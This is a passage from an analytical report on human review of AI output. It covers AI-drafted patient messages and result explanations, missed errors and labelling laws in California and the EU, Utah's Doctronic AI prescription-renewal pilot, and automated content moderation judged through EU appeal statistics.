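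A smaller study in Colorado shows why patients' confidence is a poor guide to the accuracy of a summary. In *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, four patients read 30 reports and their summaries. They were confident that they understood the original in 26% of their responses, and the summary in 98%. But a radiologist who took part told KFF Health News that ChatGPT sometimes gave findings too much or too little emphasis, which patients cannot easily detect when they don't understand the original report.

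Accuracy also depends on how the question is asked. Liz Salmi of OpenNotes tested three chatbots on questions about a clinical note and found that they did better when the user asked one thing at a time and told the software to answer as a clinician would. The people who gain most from plain language may be less likely to know these techniques. Patients who use a general chatbot have to discover them, though a patient portal can build them in.

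Another way to limit the damage from errors is to have the AI write questions instead of answers. In *Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data* (2026), He, Bhasuran and colleagues used two language models and nine anonymised patient records to produce 486 questions that patients might ask about their laboratory results. Three family physicians rated the questions over three rounds, and the researchers improved their instructions to the models after each round. In a survey of 134 patients, 25 of 30 selected questions scored at least moderately well for clarity, but only 19 did for usefulness.

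He et al. conclude that clinicians should still review GPT-4o's questions before patients see them. Review before release seems less necessary for questions than for explanations. A pointless question wastes a minute of an appointment, and the doctor can say so, whereas a wrong explanation may persuade the patient not to make an appointment at all. The physicians also disagreed about what was worth asking. Their average ratings of how appropriate the questions were ranged from 3.02 to 4.67 out of 5, so which questions passed review would depend a good deal on the reviewer.

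### What clinicians change in a draft

Clinicians differ just as much over how to answer patients. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with clinicians' replies to the same portal messages, which covered all of primary care, including test results. The three test sets contained 700 messages in total. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) calls the work an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, but the researchers used about 144,000 of those to train models.

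The researchers matched each draft to the clinician's reply sentence by sentence and calculated two shares:

- Precision (P) is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep.
- Recall (R) is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains.

They combined precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high, and treated the result as the share of editing that the draft would save. The best commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged a precision of 0.20, a recall of 0.43 and a combined score of 0.26 on 100 partly synthetic messages. On average, the clinician would have to delete four fifths of the draft and write more than half of the reply.

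That result is less damning than it sounds, because another clinician's reply, scored as a draft, got 0.24. Much of what the method counts as editing is a difference in judgment or style between competent people, so a hospital cannot use the amount of editing to measure how many errors its clinicians are finding.

The table compares the contents of clinicians' replies with those of drafts by three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers. The drafts come from before the researchers adapted the models to the task.

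| What the message contains | Clinicians' replies | AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| A question about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| A question about medication | 30% | 5% |
| A medical assessment, such as what a result means | 34% | 89% |
| A treatment plan | 19% | 82% |

The models gave explanations and advice where a clinician would often have asked a question first. Patient Care Online gives the example of a 32-year-old woman taking medication for acid reflux who wrote that she still felt sick. The AI suggested changing her diet, but her physician asked whether she might be pregnant. Every statement in the AI's draft may have been true, so a reviewer checking it line by line could have approved it.

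The best training method raised the share of drafts that included a question about symptoms to 29%, and newer and larger models may include one more often without that training. An assistant that talks directly to the patient can also ask a question and get an answer within seconds. Epic says Emmie can ask follow-up questions, though mainly to help patients find what they need.

### What clinicians miss

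Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in drafts to see whether physicians would remove them. As PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the experiment, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area each handled 18 simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which were faulty. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the faults:

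- a misspelt medicine name;
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the four faulty drafts. Each faulty draft got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only five noticed the problem with the child. Only one physician corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use.

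Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited each draft and left the error in. A log of edits to most drafts would therefore be weak evidence that clinicians catch the dangerous ones.

Holding output for review is much harder to justify if reviewers catch only a third of the errors. In the earlier worked example, the delay would then be worthwhile only if it did at most 5 units of harm per output, down from 12.

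The real figure could be higher or lower. Physicians at work may catch more errors because they often know the patient and are answering a real child's parent. But they may be less alert if errors are rarer in practice than in the experiment, where more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. Biro and colleagues suspected that the many sound drafts had already made their participants less alert. Fluent writing may add to automation bias, though *Augmentation or erosion?* identified no study that had tested this directly.

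Clinicians in real clinics can also ignore a draft, which makes its errors harmless. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used the AI's drafts only 19.4% of the time. The literature review *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also reports low uptake in live trials, where clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts they used. This offers some protection as long as clinicians reject the bad drafts, but it will not help much with omissions like the one about the child, where the draft reads well and gives sensible advice for the wrong illness.

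### Labels for text that nobody reviewed

California and the European Union require a label on certain AI-written text unless a human has reviewed it first.

| | California's AB 3030 | Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| In application since | 1 January 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Text covered | AI-generated messages to patients about their clinical information, from hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices | AI-generated or AI-altered text published to inform the public on matters of public interest |
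| What the reader must get | A disclaimer, and instructions for contacting a human | A disclosure that AI generated or altered the text |
| When no label is needed | A licensed or certified health-care provider has read and reviewed the message | A human has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility |

The California Legislature's (2024) bill does not require a disclaimer on messages about matters such as appointments and billing. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2024) explains that a required disclaimer must come at the beginning of an email and stay visible throughout an online chat. Another firm, Morgan Lewis (2024), notes that human review removes the requirement only if it happens before the message is sent. A hospital that checked its chatbot's answers the next morning would still have to label them.

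Stanford's comments therefore need no label if a physician has read them, but a California hospital that lets Emmie explain results probably has to label the explanations. The law apparently does not cover a patient's own conversation with ChatGPT, because no health-care provider is sending the message, but that patient already knows the answer comes from an AI.

The EU postponed parts of the AI Act in July 2026, but not the duty to label published text. The law firm COBALT explains that the amending regulation delayed the deadlines for high-risk systems and left the transparency duties to apply from 2 August. The Slovenian regulator AKOS adds that providers of systems already on the market got extra time for a different duty, marking synthetic content under Article 50(2). Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that the transparency provisions are in force.

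Article 50(4) does not cover most explanations of test results. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) treats text as published only if a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it. That excludes private correspondence and a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it. An AI-written web article comparing diets for people with a particular disease would count as published. A chatbot on a European patient portal would come under the Act's separate duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

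The European rule is still useful for comparison because the Commission defines review. Somebody with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check its facts. Spell-checking or cursory approval does not qualify. If AI makes substantive changes after a human approves the text, the exemption no longer applies. California's law has no such definition, although it covers messages that a patient might act on the same day.

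Under both rules, a label means that the text went out without a qualifying review. A missing label is harder to interpret, because a Californian patient cannot tell whether the doctor wrote the message, carefully corrected an AI draft or approved the draft at a glance. Carolyn Metnick, a health-care lawyer, warns that review could become a rubber stamp and notes concerns that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security.

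Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 AI explanations are wrong. If a hospital sends them unreviewed, all 20 carry a warning. If its clinicians review them and catch a third of the errors, as in Biro's simulation, about 13 wrong explanations reach patients without a warning. Review stops about seven errors but removes the patients' main reason to question the other 13. A hospital whose clinicians approve everything unread would catch no errors and, unless a regulator found out, would still avoid the warning.

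The exemption has a reasonable purpose. It gives hospitals a motive to have someone review each message, and patients might soon stop noticing a disclaimer that appeared on every message. But a label could record both that AI drafted the message and that a named reviewer, such as a nurse, approved it. California accepts a review by any licensed or certified provider, including one who has never met the patient, so naming the reviewer would also show patients whether their own clinician had seen the result. However, the label might lead some patients to distrust a message that their doctor had checked thoroughly.

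Adopting the European definition of review in California would help less than it seems to, because compliance would be hard to verify. A physician who studies a correct draft for two minutes and sends it unchanged leaves much the same record as one who sends it unread, unless the software also logs how long the draft was open. Even then, the physician might have left the draft open while doing something else.

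## Utah's AI prescription renewals

In Utah, software has begun to decide whether patients should continue a medicine they already take, whereas AI explanations of test results leave treatment decisions to a clinician. At first, a doctor approves every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. Later, doctors are to review renewals only after the software has issued them, and eventually to review only a sample.

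The software belongs to Doctronic, a company that also offers a free health chatbot and $39 video visits with doctors. KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah* reports that the service went live in December 2025, shortly before the state announced it.

### What the state waived

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can relax a state rule for one company's product for a limited time if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* says it does this mainly to gather evidence on whether the rule should change. Applicants must first give the office a version of the product to test and attack, according to its *Regulatory Relief Process*.

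The rule at issue allows only licensed prescribers to renew prescriptions. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, points out in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), published in JAMA Health Forum, that pharmacists can dispense refills but generally can't renew prescriptions. Doctors aren't paid for handling the renewal requests patients email them, often for prescriptions that have barely changed in years.

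The office, the state's Division of Professional Licensing and Doctronic signed their contract on 23 and 24 October 2025. The office published it as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Under the contract, the division will not act against Doctronic for letting software authorise renewals. It also will not discipline a Doctronic doctor for unprofessional conduct merely because the doctor is the named prescriber on a renewal that the software authorised, provided the doctor had no direct contact with the patient.

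In its FAQ, the office says that a licensed physician's name is on every renewal and that the licensing standards for these physicians are "untouched". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the contract. Patients can still sue, but once doctors stop approving renewals in advance, the name on a prescription will not show that a doctor looked at it.

Utah can waive only its own rules. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically does not allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

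### How a renewal works

The contract sets out these steps:

1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity through an outside service.
2. The patient uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches.
3. The software searches Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for a newer prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, it refers the case to a physician.
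4. The software asks what the medicine is for, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests.
5. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician.
6. The pharmacy receives the approved renewal, marked as AI-generated. A pharmacist with doubts can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

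Patients can ask for a human at any point. The software cannot start a medicine or change a dose, and patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

The list of about 190 medicines includes blood pressure pills, statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, but no controlled substances or injections. The office's May *Policy Memorandum* (2026) states that the list also excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memo proposes that patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban have current laboratory values on file before a renewal, and that patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone have a blood test within 30 days of their first renewal. These proposals suggest that the original list was less cautious than the office's description of it.

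A bigger weakness is that Surescripts shows which medicines a patient has obtained but not why, or what has happened since. Suppose a hospital stops a patient's blood pressure pill because her kidneys are failing, but nobody cancels the prescription. If she doesn't mention the hospital stay, the software will find an active prescription and a patient who wants to renew it. A physician who reviews only what the software gathered will see the same information.

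The office replied to this criticism by comparing the software with ordinary practice. It wrote in the memo that covering doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, though it acknowledged that precise national data are limited. Utah pharmacists can already supply 30 days of many medicines in an emergency without the prescriber's approval. The office also cited an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and argued that requiring a full medical record would therefore exclude many of the people the service might help most. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment, and record why any patients decline.

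This is a reasonable defence, but the memo itself points out that a pharmacist may remember the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them. The software does neither, and it treats long-term illness, where changes since the last visit matter most.

### The three phases

Published accounts of the plan disagree. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes physician review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, while other accounts refer to the first 250 patients. Nolan (2026), in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*, reported that reviewers would check a random 10% after the first stage. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* likewise describes 10% sampling in phase two. The signed contract provides for something different:

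| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Measures that Doctronic must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | Share of requests approved, agreement with physicians, successful transmission |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the software has issued it | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and time from request to pharmacy |

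Sampling therefore begins in phase three, and 10% is the top of the range. In phase two, the review moves to after release but still covers every patient. The contract sets no deadline for that review, though the state has since said it takes place soon after the renewal.

The state has also changed the rule for leaving phase one. According to the FAQ, the pilot was originally due to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines advances separately after 250 prescriptions of its own. The "per class" version is therefore close to the current rule but does not match the original contract. The threshold in the FAQ is a number of prescriptions, while the one in the contract was a number of patients, and the two can differ a lot because many patients renew several medicines.

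Counting renewals by group is clearly better than using a single total, because 250 renewals mostly of statins and blood pressure pills could then have ended advance review for blood thinners too. The contract's list sorts medicines into at least nine classes. If the groups match these classes, doctors will have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance before the whole list can move to phase two.

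In phase one, a reviewer checks renewals before they reach patients, but the reviewer works for Doctronic and will rarely have met the patient. The patient's own doctor may not know about the renewal. The contract also exempted the software from a telehealth provider's duty to keep medical records and make them available to the patient. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, lists better record-keeping and continuity of care among later changes to the pilot.

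Doctronic does not have to report how long patients wait for a renewal until phase three, after the hold has ended. Unless the office asks for this figure earlier, it will have to decide whether to end the hold without knowing how much delay the hold causes. The benefit of faster renewals could be large. The office's memo cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year. But Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes only about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, and that share includes patients who cannot afford the medicine, who would not be helped by faster renewals.

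### The first five months

The state published its first substantial results in May 2026. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the remaining 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician then reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

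For every 1,000 requests, these percentages work out roughly as follows:

- The software recommended 720 renewals and escalated 280 cases.
- The first physician accepted 655 of the 720 and questioned 65.
- The second physician accepted 43 of those 65, which left 22 that neither physician would approve without more information.
- Of the 280 escalated cases, physicians considered 193 escalations appropriate and 87 overly cautious.

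The 97% figure is more lenient than the 91% because a second physician reviewed only the cases the first had rejected, and a case counted as a success if either physician approved it. If both had been required to approve, the figure could not have exceeded 91%. By contrast, if two physicians each rejected 9% of renewals purely at random, more than 99% of renewals would still get at least one approval.

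It makes sense to consult a second physician, because some first reviewers may be stricter than their colleagues. The state claims in its slides that reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other. But in the published results, second physicians saw only the renewals that a first physician had questioned. To measure how often physicians agree overall, the state would also need second opinions on a random sample of the renewals that the first physician approved.

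Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The pilot was still in a phase designed for 250 patients, so there were probably a few hundred cases at most. If the software had recommended only 100 renewals, an observed rate of 91% would be compatible with a true rate from about 84% to 95%.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company needs a high agreement rate to leave phase one. They also knew what the software had recommended, so automation bias could have raised the rate even if they were trying to be strict. Because they judged each renewal on the information the software had collected, their agreement is weak evidence that it had asked the right questions or that patients had answered them correctly.

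Both figures are lower than the 99.2% agreement with clinicians that Nolan reported at the launch, but that number comes from a different task. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026) traces it to the company's own study of urgent-care telehealth visits, published in July 2025. According to a summary in the contract, the study compared the software's treatment plans with those of clinicians in 500 visits. It did not test whether the software could tell when a long-term medicine had stopped being suitable.

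The study's results also suggest that it counted agreement generously. The software's top diagnosis differed from the clinician's in 19% of visits, or about 95, but the treatment plans failed to match in only four. In at least 91 visits, the researchers considered the plans aligned even though the software and the clinician disagreed about the most likely illness. Many minor illnesses call for the same advice, such as rest and fluids, so the plans may really have matched, but agreement of this kind makes 99.2% a poor forecast of how often physicians would approve renewals. The fall to 91% also does not show that the software got worse.

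In an update after about three months, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had used a published risk scale to score the cases where physicians and the software disagreed, and none exceeded "minor-to-moderate risk". But physicians had reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the lack of incidents doesn't show that the software would be safe without them. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office judged that ordinary users were unlikely to come to harm.

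Doctronic may respond to the escalation results by making the software less cautious. Its other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medicines. The office, however, called overcaution appropriate for a new system. Tuning could spare patients some unnecessary waits, but it would also send more borderline cases straight to the pharmacy once phase two begins. To avoid the 87 unnecessary escalations in the example without causing harm, the software would have to distinguish them from the 193 that physicians agreed were necessary. The 91% agreement rate applies to the more cautious version, and the contract does not require Doctronic to restart phase one after such a change.

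### The demand for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it had started. They argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and interactions, and check that the medicine still works. They warned that without this review, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

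The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the AI office replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

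The reply is a good reason not to suspend phase one, but a much weaker justification for phase two, because the plan removes the protection that the reply relies on. The board's argument also has a weakness. If doctors often approve renewals from a queue after a quick look, as the office claims in its memo, many patients don't currently get the careful reassessment that the board describes. A fair test would compare the software with doctors' actual renewals, including how often each continues a medicine that should have been stopped.

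Other critics focused on the later phases. The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to the board's chair that agreement between the software and its reviewers does not by itself show that the software is safe to use independently. A renewal request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse, and the college worried that this chance would be lost. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen warned in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review would become occasional instead of continuous.

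Mello criticised the pilot a month before the board's letter, in more measured terms. She thought it deserved serious analysis and credited it with meaningful safeguards, including the escalation rules and the early physician reviews. But Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarises her article as saying that there was little information on how well the system performed and no plan for an independent evaluation. She also worried about "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to an accepted tool with much less scrutiny than the original received. Oskowitz's proposed tuning is an early test of whether the state will prevent this.

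Her other concern was who would be accountable if the software's errors injured patients. The office later found that Doctronic had written in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and had capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The company had told the public at launch that it carried malpractice insurance for the AI. In its May memo, the office proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. The state's slides list changes to the terms among the improvements, and they now list Mello as a member of the state's healthcare AI advisory group.

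The state has since started an independent evaluation and arranged for a third party to validate the data that Doctronic reports. According to its FAQ, outside evaluators will review new proposals before approval. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported in October that the programme was expanding to acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. An independent evaluation will be most useful if its reviewers can see the patients' full medical records, because Doctronic's physicians could not detect what the software had failed to collect.

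### The test for phase two

The pilot was in phase one in about August 2026, according to a Fierce Healthcare report, the latest public account to specify its phase. In late October, the office's FAQ set out the new rule for each group of medicines but did not report that any group had advanced. The contract's original 12 months ended on 24 October, and the office had to decide separately whether to continue the pilot.

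A group moves to phase two only after it reaches 250 prescriptions and the office approves the change. The office told the medical board that Doctronic would first have to demonstrate "consistent safety". The original contract requires Doctronic to report its agreement rate with physicians but sets no minimum, which gives the office a lot of discretion. Even if 250 prescriptions produced no known errors, a dangerous error rate could go undetected.

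The state has set a stricter test for the acne pilot, which lets software diagnose patients and start treatment. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. The company can apply to leave that stage only after hundreds of cases with at least 95% agreement, and only if the software has missed no case that its rules should have blocked. A severe adverse event returns the whole system to full physician review. If Utah applied the 95% threshold to Doctronic's renewals, the software would fail on the first reviewers' 91% and pass on the 97%, so the office would need to decide which figure counts before it sees the next results.

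## Automatic removal of online content

In Utah, a doctor still approves each prescription renewal before the pharmacy receives it. Large online platforms handle too many posts for people to check each one first, so a post normally becomes visible as soon as its author uploads it. Software may then remove it or suspend the author's account before any person has looked at the post. The platform notifies the author, and often a human reviews the decision only if the author appeals.

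Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes three kinds of automated moderation software. Rate limits stop accounts from posting at speeds typical of bots. Matching tools find copies of material that Meta has already judged to break its rules. Classifiers, AI models trained on reviewers' past decisions, estimate how likely a new post is to break a rule. Depending on that estimate, they may leave the post alone, remove it, show it to fewer people or send it to a reviewer.

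Both posts and automatic removals take effect before a human has reviewed them. As a result, viewers see harmful posts that nobody has checked, and authors lose posts that broke no rule. Reviewing removals before they take effect would protect authors but leave harmful posts up for longer. Reviewing posts before they appear would protect viewers but delay everyone who wants to publish.

Precision, the share of removals that were correct, measures how well a classifier treats authors, while recall, the share of rule-breaking posts it caught, measures how well it protects viewers. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures that platforms reported in the EU for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%, so its software missed nearly half of the rule-breaking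 posts. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content, which is hard to believe because its software finds most of the videos it removes. Platforms evidently calculate these figures differently.

### YouTube without its reviewers in 2020

The clearest test of removing content first and reviewing it later began at YouTube in March 2020. Until then, the company's software typically flagged suspect videos and sent them to human reviewers, who cleared millions of them every quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). That month, the company announced that it would rely more on software so that reviewers could stay at home during the pandemic.

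With few reviewers still working, YouTube let its software remove more videos than they had time to check. It knew this would take down some videos that broke no rules, but it put viewers' safety first. Limiting removals to what the reviewers could check would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

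Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) gives the total for the second quarter, about twice the first quarter's. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives the numbers of appeals, and Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* gives the numbers of reinstatements.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
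|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | About half as many | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Removals and appeals both roughly doubled, so people were about as likely to appeal a removal as before. But appeals succeeded twice as often, which suggests that the software's unreviewed removals were wrong more often. YouTube lowered its threshold for removal at the same time, so it is unclear how much of this change came from the lack of human review.

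The 161,000 reinstated videos were only 1.4% of those removed, but the number removed by mistake was probably much higher. If the software removed even a tenth of the flagged videos that reviewers would normally have cleared, it wrongly removed hundreds of thousands.

YouTube's decision fits the earlier formula for holds. The output here is a removal, and the harm from holding it (D) is the harm a bad video does while it waits for a reviewer. With fewer reviewers the wait would have been longer, so D rose. To reduce the harm from mistaken removals, YouTube also put extra resources into appeals and usually issued no strike for a video removed without human review. Three strikes within 90 days end a channel, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*.

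Later that year YouTube brought human moderators back. YouGov, citing the Financial Times, reported that the software had been "over-zealous", and that Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, thought computers lacked a human's grasp of cultural context. However, a number of removals that was a record in 2020 is now close to normal. Google's *Transparency Center* lists 20.7 million removed videos for the second half of 2025, or more than 10 million a quarter.

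### Reasons and complaints under EU law

The best current figures on automated removal come from the European Union, whose Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish them. Under Article 17, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons that mentions any use of automated means. Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Software can remove a post without human review, but qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make those decisions by automated means alone. Similarly, some people refused credit by software can ask for a human to review the decision.

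Supervision is a looser requirement than a review gate, because a supervisor need not look at every complaint. In the first half of 2025, Meta took a median of 0.9 hours to decide a complaint on Facebook or Instagram, compared with 9.2 hours to act on users' reports of illegal content on Facebook, which it says it processes manually. Deciding millions of complaints this quickly suggests that much of the process is automated, though Meta may also give complaints priority. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's mechanism for challenging decisions does not comply with the Act.

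Platforms also have to file their statements of reasons in the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. In early September 2026, it showed 3.8 billion statements from the previous six months, and 43% of the decisions were labelled fully automated.

That 43% is a poor guide to social media. The eight largest social platforms filed only 630 million statements in the second half of 2025, and unsafe products are among the most common grounds in the database, so a large part of the database probably concerns online shops. The labels are also unreliable. Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok labelled 91% of its decisions fully automated, while Facebook and Instagram labelled none that way. Yet by Meta's count, automation accounted for 81% of the posts that Facebook removed in the EU in the first half of 2025 (19.3 million of 23.8 million). X reported that it made nearly all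 its decisions without automation and on the day of the post, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

Part of the confusion may come from the form, which has separate questions about finding a violation and deciding what to do about it. The European Commission's *Statement of reason details* shows one record, for a video posted on 8 May 2026. Software detected the violation, but the platform marked the decision "Not Automated". The record doesn't show whether a reviewer watched the video or just accepted the software's suggestion.

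Social Media Today (2026) reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. Its EU moderation staff fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738. Facebook's use of automation varies widely by type of violation. In the first half of 2025, automation accounted for 99% of spam removals, but only 15% of removals for bullying and 11% for violence and incitement. Judgments in those last two categories often depend on who is speaking to whom.

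Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million content moderation decisions that users appealed, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports a higher share for the second half of 2025, when platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. The share ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online retailer SHEIN. YouTube's figure was 50% in 2020, but the EU complaints cover more than removed videos, so the drop does not reliably measure any change in the accuracy of its software.

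### Why reversals do not measure errors

Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the Act provides to a "self-graded error rate". It is a bad substitute because most people never appeal, and those who do are not typical.

Let e be the share of removals that are wrong, w the share of wrongly removed authors who appeal, and r the share of rightly removed authors who appeal. If the platform decides every appeal correctly, the reversal rate is

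e × w / (e × w + (1 − e) × r).

The same error rate can produce very different reversal rates, depending on who appeals. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, for an error rate of 10%. If 20% of the wronged authors and 2% of the others appeal, the platform gets 20 valid appeals and 18 invalid ones, and reverses 53% of the removals appealed. If instead 5% of the wronged authors and 10% of the others appeal, it gets 5 valid appeals and 90 invalid ones, and reverses 5%.

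Facebook's EU figures for the first half of 2025 show how much this can matter in practice.

| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Complaints | Posts restored | Restored, per complaint | Restored, per removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 41,393 | 38,730 | 94% | 2.5% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 197,216 | 22,804 | 12% | 2.5% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 396,344 | 218,366 | 55% | 7.6% |
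| Spam | 10,943,611 | 389,031 | 105,829 | 27% | 1.0% |
| All reasons, including others | 23,800,120 | 2,253,559 | 786,034 | 35% | 3.3% |

Judged by reversals, Facebook's cybersecurity removals look disastrous and its hate speech removals fairly sound. But it restored the same share of posts in both categories. The difference is that authors complained about 21% of the hate speech removals and under 3% of the cybersecurity ones. (Some complaints and restorations concern posts removed before January, so the percentages are approximate.)

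The share of removals that are later reversed is not an error rate either, because it leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed. In 2020, YouTube upheld about 164,000 removals on appeal and reversed 161,000, and nobody appealed the other 11 million. Even if YouTube decided every appeal correctly, its error rate could have been anywhere from 1.4% to 98.6%. The upper figure is implausible, but only evidence from outside the appeals can rule it out.

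Platforms can also influence who appeals. By Maynard's count, YouTube issued about 1.5 million suspensions in the EU for "manifestly unfounded" complaints in the second half of 2025. The suspensions may have spared reviewers many hopeless appeals, but the threat of suspension could also discourage people with a good case.

The bias affects safety checks as well as public statistics. After Meta launches a classifier, it monitors how many users appeal and how often they win, and its engineers may investigate if the numbers look abnormal. If a faulty classifier mostly removes posts by people who don't appeal, these numbers will look normal. Meta also audits random samples of decisions, which can expose this fault because the samples include posts that nobody disputed.

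In late 2025 Meta began publishing an accuracy figure for all removals, whether or not anyone appealed. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so about one in ten was a mistake. Earlier that year, Facebook had restored 3.3% of removed posts in the EU after complaints. If both figures applied to the same posts, complaints would have corrected only about a third of the mistakes. This estimate is rough because the first figure is worldwide and the second covers only the EU, but it is much better evidence than the 35% reversal rate.

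Viewers influence the statistics even less, because most people who see a harmful post scroll past it. In the first half of 2025, people who had reported Facebook posts complained 1.9 million times that Meta had left the posts up, and Meta then removed about 190,000. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows that an outside reviewer can disagree with platforms more often. When the centre, an independent body that hears disputes between users and platforms, could see the disputed post, it disagreed with the platform in 63% of cases about posts left up and 52% of cases about posts removed. These percentages also come from disputes that people cared enough to pursue, so they don't measure how often platforms err.

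### Meta's change in January 2025

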